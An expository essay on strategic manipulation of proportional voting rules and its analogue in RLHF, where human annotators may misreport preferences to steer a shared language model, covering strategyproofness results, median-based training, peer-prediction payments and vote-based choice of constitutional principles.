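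Ties explain much of Chamberlin–Courant's bad result. An election with eight candidates and four seats has 70 possible committees. If each of 24 voters approves three random candidates, a given committee has a 13/14 chance of including at least one candidate a particular voter approves. It therefore has a (13/14)²⁴, or about 17%, chance of representing all 24 voters, so on average about twelve committees tie with a perfect score. A voter can often improve their prospects by casting a ballot that removes some of the committees they like less from the tie.

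Suppose there are two seats and four candidates, a, b, c and d. One voter approves a, b and c, and everyone else approves all four. Under Chamberlin–Courant, all six committees tie, and half of them give the first voter two approved members. If this voter reports only a, then ab, ac and ad remain, and two of these three contain two approved members. If a fair lottery breaks the tie, the lie raises the voter's expected number of approved members from 1.5 to about 1.67. This small gain is enough for the election to count as manipulable. Under PAV, an honest ballot guarantees the voter two approved members, because PAV also gives credit for a voter's second approved member.

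Lackner and Skowron acknowledge that even minor changes to the set of tied committees can count as a gain. They also found that when voters approved two candidates each, the share of manipulable elections did not clearly approach the share under Chamberlin–Courant as p grew. Even a tiny weight on a second approved member breaks many ties. Their percentages are therefore better evidence that voters can often make small gains than that they can often win an extra seat.

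### How many voters have an opportunity

The share of manipulable elections is also a poor measure of how often an individual voter could gain by manipulating. If only one of the 24 voters could gain in each manipulable election, PAV's 70.8% would mean that the average voter could do so in only about 3% of elections. If many could gain, the average would be much higher.

In *Strategic Voting under Incomplete Information in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, a master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, Tsiaxiras (2021) simulated elections under PAV, sequential PAV and Phragmén's rule, with five candidates, three seats and several numbers of voters. Each voter's ballot was equally likely to be any non-empty set of candidates. One experiment used 1,000 elections and recorded whether any voter could gain. Another used 2,000 pairs of an election and a voter and recorded whether that voter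 could gain.

Tsiaxiras calls a voter a free-rider only if the approved candidates they drop are still certain to win afterwards. This excludes voters who drop an approved candidate to stop that candidate from winning. Suppose six voters with ballots abc, abd, ad, ab, bc and cd fill two seats under PAV. The committees ab, ac and bd tie. If the first voter drops b, only ac wins. This guarantees that voter two approved members by ruling out bd, which has only one.

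Under PAV, about twice as many elections allowed free-riding as allowed other kinds of lies. For individual voters, opportunities to free-ride were about ten times as common as opportunities for other lies. Tsiaxiras suggests that when free-riding works, many voters can usually do it, while other lies may require a very specific ballot.

Two examples from the thesis, each with two seats, illustrate the difference. In the first, ten voters approve ab and ten approve ac. PAV returns a tie between ab and ac, and any of the twenty voters can break it in their own favour by dropping a. In the second, eleven voters have the ballots ad, ad, ae, ae, cd, cd, ce, ce, ce, a and d, and the committees ac and de tie. The voter who approves only a can break the tie in favour of ac by falsely approving c, and the voter who approves only d can break it in favour of de by falsely approving e. The other nine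 voters gain nothing from either result, since each of them approves one member of each committee.

Lies other than free-riding were considerably more common under sequential PAV and Phragmén's rule than under PAV. This may be partly because a false ballot can change the order in which these rules fill seats, but the thesis does not settle the cause.

In another experiment, the potential manipulator could not see one or two of the other voters' ballots. Only lies that were safe and profitable, in much the same sense as in the previous section, counted as opportunities to manipulate. Under PAV with ten voters, three candidates and two seats, opportunities were more common when one or two ballots were hidden than when none were. With four voters, hiding two of the three other ballots seemed to remove all opportunities.

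Some of the additional opportunities are for lies that gain nothing in the actual election, so the increase does not mean that less informed voters succeed more often. A fully informed voter has an opportunity only if the lie changes the actual result, while a voter who lacks one ballot has an opportunity if the lie would help for at least one possible version of that ballot and do no harm for any other.

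### Larger electorates and divided opinions

One voter's lie can change the result only if the contest is close, which becomes less likely as the electorate grows. If each of n voters approves each candidate with probability 1/2, two given candidates receive the same number of approvals with probability about 1/√(πn). This is about 11% for 25 voters, 1.1% for 2,500 and 0.11% for 250,000.

Random ballots of this kind also make close contests unusually common. If one candidate is more popular than another, the expected gap between them grows in proportion to the number of voters, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Exact ties then become rare much faster than the formula suggests.

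Simulations in *Manipulation of Hamming-based Approval Voting for Multiple Referenda and Committee Elections* (Barrot, Lang and Yokoo, 2017) show both effects for a different family of rules. These rules do not fix the number of winners, and voters want the outcome to match their ballot on as many candidates as possible. Majority rule, at one end of the family, elects every candidate whom more than half the voters approve. Minimax, at the other end, considers only the voter who disagrees most with the outcome. The rules in between ignore a certain number of the best-served voters and minimise the others' total disagreement.

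Minimax can let a single voter override a large majority. Suppose nine voters approve abc and one approves ab. The outcomes abc and ab tie, because each disagrees with some voter about one candidate. If the tie-breaking rule favours larger committees and then alphabetical order, abc wins. But if the last voter reports only a, then ab and ac are the only outcomes that disagree with no ballot on more than one candidate, so ab wins, which is the last voter's ideal result even though the other nine prefer abc.

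Barrot and colleagues generated 10,000 elections with 25 voters and three to five candidates for each of two models of opinion. In the first model, each voter approved each candidate with probability 1/2. The second model represented an electorate divided into two camps, each with 40% of voters and its own randomly chosen approval probability for each candidate. The remaining 20% voted at random.

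In both models, rules that gave more weight to badly served voters were manipulable more often. With random ballots, manipulability increased almost linearly from majority rule to minimax. In the divided electorate, it fell slightly for rules close to minimax but remained high. This agrees with Lackner and Skowron's result, although these rules help badly served voters in a different way from PAV.

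In elections with five candidates and 5 to 65 voters, the share of manipulable elections generally fell as the number of voters increased, and it fell noticeably faster in the divided electorate. These results cannot show what percentage of large elections are manipulable under PAV, because Barrot and colleagues did not test fixed-size committees. The effect of committee size is also hard to isolate, because the simulations by Lackner and Skowron and by Tsiaxiras change the number of candidates or voters whenever they change the number of seats.

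### How much a lie gains, and what happens if others copy it

Even a substantial individual gain from manipulation can disappear when others manipulate in the same way. In Tsiaxiras's example, ten voters approve a and b, and ten approve a and c. If a fair lottery breaks the tie between the committees ab and ac, an honest voter expects 1.5 approved members. A single voter who drops a from their ballot gets two for certain, a gain of half a member.

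If all twenty voters drop a, whom they all approve, ten ballots are for b and ten for c. The committee bc then wins, and each voter has only one approved member. It also wins under PAV if only four voters from each camp drop a, with a score of 20 against 19 each for ab and ac.

| Voters who drop a | PAV score of ab and ac | PAV score of bc | Expected approved members per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
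| None | 25 each | 20 | 1.5 |
| One ab voter | 24.5 and 24 | 20 | 2 for ab voters, 1 for ac voters |
| Three from each camp | 20.5 each | 20 | 1.5 |
| Four from each camp | 19 each | 20 | 1 |

The simulations above change one ballot at a time and leave the others honest, so they cannot detect this kind of collective loss or show where the process will stop if voters keep responding to each other.

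*Representing the Insincere* (Lee, 2018) approaches that question with theory instead of simulations. Lee looks for an equilibrium, a combination of ballots in which no voter can gain by changing their own. The resulting committee should satisfy proportional justified representation according to the voters' true preferences, even if their ballots are false. Lee also assumes that voting is very slightly inconvenient, so people stay at home if their ballot cannot improve the result for them.

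Lee's rule is a variant of a procedure called Greedy Monroe, which works as follows when the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats:

1. Find all candidates with approvals from at least n/k of the remaining ballots.
2. Elect one of them at random, and remove exactly n/k of the ballots that approve that candidate.
3. Repeat until the committee is full or no candidate has enough approvals.
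4. Fill any remaining seats with randomly chosen candidates.

The rule is not strategyproof, but Lee proves that it always has a suitable equilibrium if every voter disapproves of at least k candidates and is cautious enough to compare lotteries by their worst results first. In this equilibrium, each voter either abstains or names one candidate they truly approve of.

Suppose six voters fill three seats, so each candidate needs two approvals. In one equilibrium, two voters name a, two name b and two name c. If a supporter of a tries to free-ride by naming b instead, a no longer has enough approvals, and the last seat goes to a randomly chosen candidate, whom the voter may dislike. Free-riding works only when a candidate has more approvals than it needs, and here each candidate has exactly two.

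Voters may not find this equilibrium on their own. Everyone staying at home is also an equilibrium, because no individual can reach the required two approvals alone, and it leaves the whole committee to chance. An accurate pre-election poll can help an individual to free-ride, but Lee suggests it could also guide voters to the better result.

No rule that always elects a definite committee and treats voters alike can remove this dependence on coordination. Lee proves that if such a rule always has an equilibrium when voting is costly, some of its equilibria violate proportional justified representation. The proof uses four voters, two seats and candidates a, b and c. Three voters each approve a different candidate, and the fourth is indifferent. One candidate, say c, must lose. Its supporter gets the worst possible result and the fourth voter doesn't care who wins, so both must have abstained.

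Suppose the fourth voter also approves c. The two supporters of c make up a full quota, so c must win, and the old ballots can no longer be an equilibrium. The first three voters have the same preferences as before, so only the fourth can have a reason to change. This voter must therefore have a ballot that gets c elected. But if the rule treats voters alike, the third voter could have used that ballot in the original election, so the original ballots were not an equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

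### What real ballots can reveal

People vote strategically in some proportional elections. Lee cites a study of Finland and one of Sweden's 2010 general election as evidence. The Swedish study concerns threshold insurance voting, in which supporters of a large party vote for a smaller ally that might otherwise win too few votes to enter parliament. This resembles free-riding, because these voters rely on others to elect their favourite party and use their own vote where it may matter more. But it takes little calculation, since voters only need to know that the ally is close to a publicly known threshold.

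It is much harder to recognise free-riding in a set of approval ballots. In the five-voter example from the second section, a voter who approves a, b and d gets d elected by reporting only d. Anyone who later studies the ballots sees a voter who seems to like only d. A researcher who treats the ballots as honest and searches them for opportunities to free-ride will not find one for this voter, because a ballot with a single name has no other names to omit.

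A simulation based on real ballots can miss voters who have already voted strategically. It also treats every omission as disapproval, so it may overestimate the opportunities for manipulation if people left off candidates only because they did not know them. Schulze faced the same difficulty with the Cambridge ballots.

A laboratory experiment can assign preferences, for example by paying participants according to which candidates win. The researcher then knows which ballots are false and can check whether participants chose the best ballot for themselves. But participants know exactly what each committee is worth to them, and real voters may not, so the results may not apply directly to public elections.

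### Vote management

Parties can solve the coordination problem that individual free-riders face. Under STV, a party can ask its supporters to spread their first choices evenly among its candidates, a practice Schulze calls vote management.

Suppose 100 voters fill four seats. One party has 60 supporters and candidates a, b and c, and the other has 40 supporters and candidates d and e. A candidate needs 21 votes to be sure of a seat, and every voter ranks their own party's candidates first.

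| | a | b | c | d | e | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices without management | 36 | 14 | 10 | 24 | 16 | |
| After surpluses transfer | 21 | 21 | 18 | 21 | 19 | 2 to 2 |
| First choices with management | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 16 | |
| After d's surplus transfers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 19 | 3 to 1 |

Without vote management, the larger party's candidates a and b each keep a full quota of 21 votes, which leaves only 18 for c, so e wins the last seat with 19. With vote management, a, b and c each have 20 votes, so e comes last and is eliminated. The party wins three seats instead of two, although no voter has switched parties.

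Like a free-rider, a supporter of a who ranks c first relies on others to elect a. But no supporter could achieve this result alone. If one voter moves from a to c, a and b still reach the quota, and c still ends up with 18 votes. Testing changes to one ballot at a time would therefore reveal no successful manipulation, even though a party could gain a seat by coordinating 16 of its supporters.

The party also needs good information and disciplined voters. If all its supporters rank its three candidates first, their 60 votes make up two full quotas, so the party is sure of two seats however those votes are spread among the three. But if some supporters leave out the party's other candidates or pass their votes to a rival, a popular candidate who gave up first-choice votes could lose.

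### Satellite parties

Some parliaments combine local constituencies with party lists. In a compensatory system, the list seats make up for disproportional results in the constituencies, so a party that has won many local seats gets fewer list seats. A large party can avoid this reduction by setting up a satellite party that competes only for list votes, as happened in South Korea in 2020.

Suppose a parliament has 50 constituency seats and 50 list seats. Party A wins 35 constituencies and party B wins 15. In the list vote, A and B get 40% each and party C gets 20%. The system sets aside any constituency seats won by parties without list votes. It then divides the rest of the 100 seats in proportion to the list vote and subtracts from each party's share the constituency seats it already holds.

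| | A and its satellite | B and its satellite | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No satellites | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Only A uses a satellite | 61 | 26 | 13 |
| A and B both use satellites | 55 | 35 | 10 |

Without satellites, A gets only five list seats because it already has 35 of the 40 seats it is entitled to. If A's supporters give their list votes to a satellite, the system sets A's 35 seats aside and divides the other 65. The satellite gets 40% of them, or 26, because it has no constituency seats to subtract. Together, the two parties hold 61 seats with the support of 40% of voters.

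Once A has a satellite, B can raise its total from 26 to 35 seats by setting up its own. But then no constituency seats count against any party's list seats, so the compensation disappears. Party C gets half the seats it would have had if neither large party had set up a satellite.

The tactic resembles free-riding under PAV, where voters leave a winning candidate off their ballots to hide that they are already represented. A large party hides its existing representation by using a different name for its list.

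However, the ballots may still be sincere. A supporter of A may want the satellite to win list seats, and the party has changed the options. Strategyproofness does not cover such changes, because it takes the candidates or parties as given. Electoral law could treat a party and its satellite as one when allocating seats, but would then need a way to distinguish satellites from independent allies.

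## Training one policy on feedback from strategic annotators

People who rate a language model's responses may have reasons to misreport their preferences, as voters do, because their ratings shape a shared outcome. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare responses to the same prompt. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how developers usually combine these judgements and fit a reward model, which scores any possible response. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The trained model is a policy, meaning a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over responses.

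Annotators share one policy even when they disagree. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that work on RLHF assumes annotators do not misrepresent their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption.

In their model, each response has d features, such as length or formality, and each of L annotators gives every feature a positive or negative weight. A response's reward for an annotator is the sum of its feature values multiplied by that annotator's weights. Annotators choose between responses with some randomness. If x and y have rewards r(x) and r(y), the annotator prefers x with probability

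e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)).

An annotator who values x 1 unit more than the alternative chooses x about 73% of the time, and one who values it 3 units more chooses it about 95% of the time. The training method infers the strength of a preference from this consistency, so annotators can exaggerate a preference by choosing the same option more consistently than they would if they answered honestly.

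A strategic annotator answers as if they had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can raise their true expected reward from the policy in this way, whatever data the others submit, and ε-strategyproof if no annotator can raise it by more than ε. The definition leaves out lies that fit no set of weights, such as flipping a few selected answers. Considering fewer lies makes an impossibility result stronger but a guarantee weaker.

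### How one annotator can ruin a policy

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that annotators can manipulate two existing methods for handling diverse preferences. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of the annotators' total reward, and MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-served annotator. In their examples, each response has two features. Response a scores 1/2 on both, while response b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. The first annotator's true weights are 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second, but she pretends that her weight on the second is −1.

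| Method | Second annotator's weights | Honest answers | After the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Social Welfare | 0, 1 | Total reward: **a** 1, b 0.75 | Total reward: a 0.5, **b** 0.75 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 1/2, 1/2 | Lowest reward: **a** 0.5, b 0.375 | Lowest reward: a 0, **b** 0.375 |

In both cases, the lie raises the first annotator's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. Under MaxMin-RLHF, lying works much like hiding an approval under PAV, because the annotator gains influence by appearing badly served.

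A single lie can also do far more damage. Suppose ten annotators care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about humour, each with weight 1. Response a scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Response b scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for humour and 1 for its number of headings, which nobody cares about. If everyone answers honestly, a has a total reward of 9.9 and b has 0.01. If the eleventh annotator pretends to care only about headings, with weight 10, b's reported total rises to 10 and the policy produces b. This lie gains the eleventh annotator 0.01 and lowers the true average reward from 0.9 to less than 0.001.

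This is a numerical version of the paper's proof that one strategic annotator can make the policy learned by Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. The construction relies on the other annotators' preferences being so weak that their combined strength is no greater than the strongest preference one annotator can report. If the ten annotators in the example each gave accuracy a weight of 2 and no one could report a weight above 10, the same lie would fail by 19.8 to 10. The proof measures the loss in total reward. The loss in average reward is L times smaller, but the lie still destroys almost all the reward the annotators could have had.

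### What strategyproofness costs

A strategyproof method would prevent such lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it must sometimes produce a policy much worse than the best available. They measure a policy by its average welfare, the mean of all annotators' true rewards, on a scale where an annotator's favourite response is worth 1. With L annotators, any strategyproof method falls short of the best possible average by at least (L − 1)/L in the worst case, and its approximation ratio, the welfare it achieves divided by the best possible, is at most 1/L. With ten annotators, it can therefore lose 90% of the achievable welfare, and collecting more comparisons does not help.

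The proof turns a training method into a voting rule that elects whichever response the policy produces for a single prompt. Each possible response has its own feature, so annotators can value the responses in any way. To represent a voter's ranking, an annotator assigns a reward of 1 to the first choice, slightly less than 1 to the second, and rewards close to 0 to the others, in decreasing order. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it is either a dictatorship or can elect at most two of the candidates.

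A dictatorship and a policy that only ever produces two responses can both lead to low welfare. Under a dictatorship, suppose the dictator ranks a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The policy produces a, which gives an average reward of 1/L, although b would give almost 1. If the policy only ever produces two responses, all the annotators may agree that two others are far better.

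Language models usually sample their responses, so the proof also needs to cover randomised policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem that every strategyproof random voting rule is a lottery over dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed candidates. They give each annotator a different favourite but the same second choice, taken from a list of K candidates. No dictatorship elects the shared second choice. Each two-candidate rule can elect only two candidates, so there is at least one candidate on the list whom these rules elect with probability at most 2/K. If that candidate is the shared second choice and K is large, the policy almost always produces a response that at most one annotator likes.

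This extension has a gap, because Gibbard's theorem requires that lying never raises a voter's expected reward, for any rewards that fit their ranking, while the construction tests only one set of rewards per ranking. Suppose a voter ranks a, b, c and gets b for certain by being honest, or a or c with equal probability by lying. With the construction's rewards of about 1, 0.99 and 0, lying reduces the expected reward from 0.99 to 0.5. With rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, which fit the same ranking, lying would raise it from 0.1 to 0.5.

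A strategyproof training method can treat these two annotators differently because their comparisons reveal more than a ranking. The voting rule in the proof depends only on rankings, so it may fail the condition in Gibbard's theorem even if the training method is strategyproof. The problem does not affect policies that always produce the same response to a prompt, because a ranking is enough to compare outcomes that are certain. The bound may also hold for randomised policies, but proving it would take a different argument. Describing all strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected reward is a long-standing open problem, according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026).

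Even where the proof is complete, the result is only analogous to the committee theorem. A policy that maximises average welfare can ignore a large minority, just as AV can, so it does not guarantee proportional representation. AV is strategyproof because voters cannot exaggerate on an approval ballot, so in committee elections the conflict arises only when proportionality is also required. In RLHF, strategyproofness conflicts even with maximising total reward, because the best policy depends on how strongly people feel, which they can misstate.

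### Replacing the mean with a median

Kleine Buening and colleagues then look for a method that works well under additional assumptions. Maximising average welfare amounts to using the mean of the annotators' weights, which any annotator can shift as far as they like by exaggerating. The median is harder to shift. If three annotators give formality the weights 1, −1 and −2, the median is −1, and the first annotator cannot raise it by reporting a weight above 1.

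| | Weights | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 1, −1, −2 | −0.67 | −1 |
| First annotator exaggerates | 4, −1, −2 | **0.33** | −1 |

The exaggeration makes the mean positive, so a policy based on the mean would become formal. The median stays at −1, and the first annotator could move it only by reporting a weight below −1, which would make the median more negative.

The proposed method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

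1. For each annotator, find the weights that make their answers most likely. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence region that very probably contains the weights behind the annotator's answers.
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median separately for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians.
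5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in the fourth step stops the method from favouring a policy only because the data say little about it.

The guarantee rests on the strong assumption that a policy can set the average value of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then pushes each feature with a positive median weight as high as possible and each one with a negative median weight as low as possible. With an odd number of annotators and exact knowledge of their weights, this is a majority vote on each feature. Annotators gain nothing by exaggerating, because only the sign of a weight counts, and reporting the wrong sign can only help the other side.

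Annotators can manipulate the median too if features compete with each other. Suppose a policy must choose between brief and detailed responses, and three annotators value brevity and detail at (2, 1), (1, 5) and (4, 3). The medians are 2 for brevity and 3 for detail, so the policy produces detailed responses. If the first annotator reports (5, 1), the median for brevity rises to 4 and the policy produces brief responses instead. The annotator's true reward rises from 1 to 2, while the total for all three falls from 9 to 7.

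Even when features are independent, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because it has to estimate the weights from noisy answers. An annotator with a weak preference may gain by exaggerating it, so that an estimation error does not give it the wrong sign. If each annotator makes T comparisons, the bounds have the following form, ignoring constants and logarithms:

possible gain from lying: κ √(d/T)

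loss of average welfare: √(d/L) + κ* L √(d/T)

Here κ is large if an annotator's comparisons reveal little about the features that some possible policy would emphasise. The second coefficient, κ*, measures the same thing for the best policy only, using the annotator whose comparisons are least informative. The bound on lost welfare also holds if annotators exaggerate whenever it benefits them, since exaggerating a report that has the right sign only helps keep that sign right. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend both bounds to multi-step tasks.

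Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain from lying. Doubling the number of annotators reduces the first part of the welfare loss by about 30%, but it doubles the second part unless each annotator also makes four times as many comparisons, which means eight times as many in total. The omitted constant can also be large, since it grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. This is because people who nearly always choose the same side reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

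The first part of the loss comes from using the median instead of the mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that it disappears as the number of annotators grows, which is true if weights are distributed symmetrically but not in general. If a third of annotators give a feature a weight of 4 and the rest give it −1, the mean is about 0.67, but the median is −1 however many annotators there are, so the method pushes the feature in the wrong direction. Their proof assumes only that extreme weights are rare, which does not rule out this case. The preprint contains no experiments, so it does not show how often real preferences are this lopsided.

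### Voting on pairs of responses

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume linear rewards, but they ignore estimation and let annotators report their weights directly. In their setup, the model faces a series of queries and chooses between two responses to each. Its choice on each query depends only on which response each annotator prefers, and extra support for a response can never make the model less likely to choose it. If every annotator prefers the same response, the model must choose it.

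Every such rule is strategyproof. Examples include a majority vote on each query and a random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen annotator. A single policy can match the average rewards of a random dictatorship exactly or as closely as desired, so developers would not need a separate model for each annotator.

These rules avoid the impossibility result because each query offers only two responses, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when there are at least three candidates. A chatbot that writes its own answers chooses from a vast number of responses, so the positive result applies less directly to it.

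The setting also affects whether ordinary RLHF, which pools all answers without recording who gave them, is strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it is if annotators always choose the response they prefer and the model faces the same mix of queries in use as in training. Each answer then counts as one vote, which nobody can exaggerate. But if honest annotators answer with some randomness, someone who would honestly choose x 73% of the time can gain by choosing it every time.

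*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work that reaches a less favourable conclusion. Pooled training can act like the Borda count, which ranks responses by how many comparisons they win. This can give annotators a reason to misreport. Suppose three annotators rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. If each compares every pair, b wins seven comparisons, a six and c two. If one of the first three falsely prefers c to b, a and b tie at six and a wins the alphabetical tie-break. The lie works because the policy must settle on one of the three responses, so an answer about b and c also affects a's chances.

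Ignoring the strength of preferences can lead to poor choices. If nine annotators prefer a by 1 unit each and a tenth prefers b by 100, a random dictatorship chooses a 90% of the time, although b is better by 91 units in total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss under random dictatorship is unlimited unless the welfare measure counts only one person.

They found much smaller losses with real preferences. They fitted weights to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare in all four datasets, because none contained a small group with intense preferences opposed by a nearly indifferent majority. For the language-model responses, random dictatorship still left some annotators worse off than if the model had chosen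 between responses at random. They assumed people's recorded choices were honest.

### Paying for honest feedback

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile while still taking the strength of preferences into account. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers a platform that adapts one model for several clients, each of whom reports a reward function. The platform maximises total reported reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. The paper shows that suitable payments make truthful reporting optimal, and approximately optimal if the reports contain errors.

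Many schemes of this kind extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss that their report causes the others. In the example with eleven annotators, it would charge the liar 9.9 for changing the response from a to b, far more than the 0.01 they gain. The mechanism requires rewards that can be expressed in money. It also suits companies that buy a customised model better than it suits annotators, whom developers normally pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them often impractical.

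Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's, since nobody can check a subjective judgement directly. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a version that uses one person's answer to predict another's and pays the first person for the accuracy of that prediction. An annotator earns the most by answering honestly if everyone else does too. But other equilibria exist, and the paper proposes a punishment when all participants give the same answer.

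In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) design such payments for comparisons like those in RLHF. Honesty is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who deviates alone expects to earn less. It also pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. Each annotator needs to compare only one pair. The design assumes that if people tend to prefer a to b and b to c, they prefer a to c at least as reliably.

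A higher expected payment may not be enough to make annotators honest if, for example, they receive a bonus only above a certain score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore require that no strategy give an annotator a better chance of exceeding any given score than honesty does. They found that no existing mechanism naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when there are only two possible answers.

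Peer prediction works best against annotators who answer carelessly or guess which answers will pay. Its guarantees don't cover annotators who may accept lower pay to change the model's political views.

### Do people misreport to steer a model?

There is little direct evidence that annotators have misreported to steer a language model, but people do behave strategically towards recommendation algorithms. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment with a music player in which half the participants were told that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end. The other half were told only that researchers would use their behaviour to study people's music preferences. The experiment also varied what participants believed about how the algorithm learned. Participants changed their behaviour in response, and the effect was not limited to the most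 active ones. In a survey afterwards, nearly half clearly reported doing the same on platforms they normally use.

These users were shaping recommendations for themselves, so they received the full benefit of any change. An annotator who shares a policy with thousands of others usually has much less influence and less reason to answer strategically. The incentive is stronger if there are few annotators or a group coordinates its answers.

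Public chatbots also collect feedback from people the developer has not selected. Users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 could mark each message with a thumbs up or down, and *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that they liked 3.4% of messages from the smaller version and 4.0% from the larger one. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) analyses conversations and ratings from the first few months. The researchers could compare users' ratings with paid crowdworkers' ratings, but a disagreement may come from a mistake or a sincere difference of opinion as easily as from an attempt to influence the model.

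Even annotators who are not trying to steer a model often give answers that do not reflect stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people sometimes answer without having an opinion or form one on the spot. In its analysis of two RLHF datasets, excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harmfulness judgement for 18.6% of prompts. Such annotators are also a problem for the median method, which assumes that each person answers according to a fixed set of weights.

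## Giving groups a proportional share of a model's behaviour

Even if annotators answer honestly and consistently, developers must decide how much influence each group gets over a shared model. They could let people vote on which written principles the model should follow, or they could divide the probabilities of the model's possible responses among groups. The committee theorem applies to proportional rules for choosing principles, because each principle is either chosen or not, like a candidate in a committee election. It does not apply to probabilities, because a rule can divide them in any ratio.

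### Choosing principles by vote

Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing a constitution is a committee election in which the candidates are values.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes a real example, in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults how a chatbot should behave. Participants could submit statements and vote on each other's by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation.

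Huang and colleagues used the online platform Polis, which sorted participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. For each statement, they multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement to get a measure called group-aware consensus. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off score at 0.723.

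This rule is not proportional, because a group can't get a principle onto the list without support from the other group. Suppose nine people choose three principles. Six approve a, b and c, and the other three approve only d. If these are the two opinion groups, every principle scores 0. Alphabetical tie-breaking then selects a, b and c, and the supporters of d get nothing although they make up a full quota.

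*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles also govern the model when people who reject them use it. This criticism is only partly fair, because a majority can't impose a principle that the other opinion group opposes: low agreement in either group keeps the score low. But people who disagree with most of their own group don't have this protection, and a minority can block principles more easily than it can add them.

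The lack of proportionality may have mattered little in this case, because participants mostly agreed. The median statement scored 0.25 for polarisation, on a scale from 0 (unanimity) to 1 (an even split between agreement and disagreement). Proportionality would matter more with a more divided public, and Bachmann and colleagues note that the process offers no formal guarantees.

In return, the rule gives participants little reason to free-ride. If the opinion groups are fixed, withholding agreement from a popular statement lowers that statement's score and leaves the others unchanged, much as under AV. However, the groups depend on the votes, so someone who could get Polis to place them in a smaller group would gain influence. One person's vote changes the rate of agreement in a group of 300 by more than twice as much as in a group of 700.

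*Generative social choice* does aim for proportionality. A language model helps draft statements, and the process selects a slate of k of them to represent the n participants. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) proposes balanced justified representation, which requires that it be possible to assign each participant to one statement on the slate, with about n/k participants per statement, so that no group of at least n/k participants shares an objection. A group shares an objection if all its members rate the same statement at or above a certain level and their assigned statements below it.

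The equal assignment prevents a small group from getting as much of the slate as a large one. A later paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), explains that without this requirement, a slate with one statement for a proposal and one against could qualify even if nearly everyone was on the same side.

If participants rate statements only as acceptable or unacceptable, this requirement implies justified representation. When at least n/k people all accept the same statement, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they accept, and that statement is on the slate. For the numbers of participants and statements it covers, the committee theorem therefore applies to any weakly efficient rule that meets this requirement and always picks a single slate from a fixed list.

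### Leaving out a popular principle

Suppose 100 people use PAV to choose four principles for a model. Everyone approves an honesty principle (h). In addition, 36 privacy campaigners approve two privacy principles (p and s), 34 people approve an accessibility principle (a), and 30 approve a principle of political balance (b).

| Principles chosen | PAV score, honest ballots | PAV score, campaigners leave out h |
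|---|---|---|
| h, p, a, b | **150** | 132 |
| h, p, s, a | 147 | **135** |
| h, p, s, b | 145 | 133 |
| p, s, a, b | 118 | 118 |

With honest ballots, each group gets h and one principle of its own. The campaigners' second principle, s, would add 36 × 1/3 = 12 points, while b adds 30 × 1/2 = 15. If the campaigners leave h off their ballots, they appear to have one approved principle instead of two, so s adds 36 × 1/2 = 18 points and replaces b. h keeps its place because the other 64 people still approve it.

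Not all the campaigners need to lie. Each one who leaves out h raises the value of s by 1/6 of a point, so 18 of them bring s level with b and 19 put it ahead. AV would have chosen h, p, s and a from the honest ballots, so the lie gives the largest group back the advantage it loses under PAV's declining weights.

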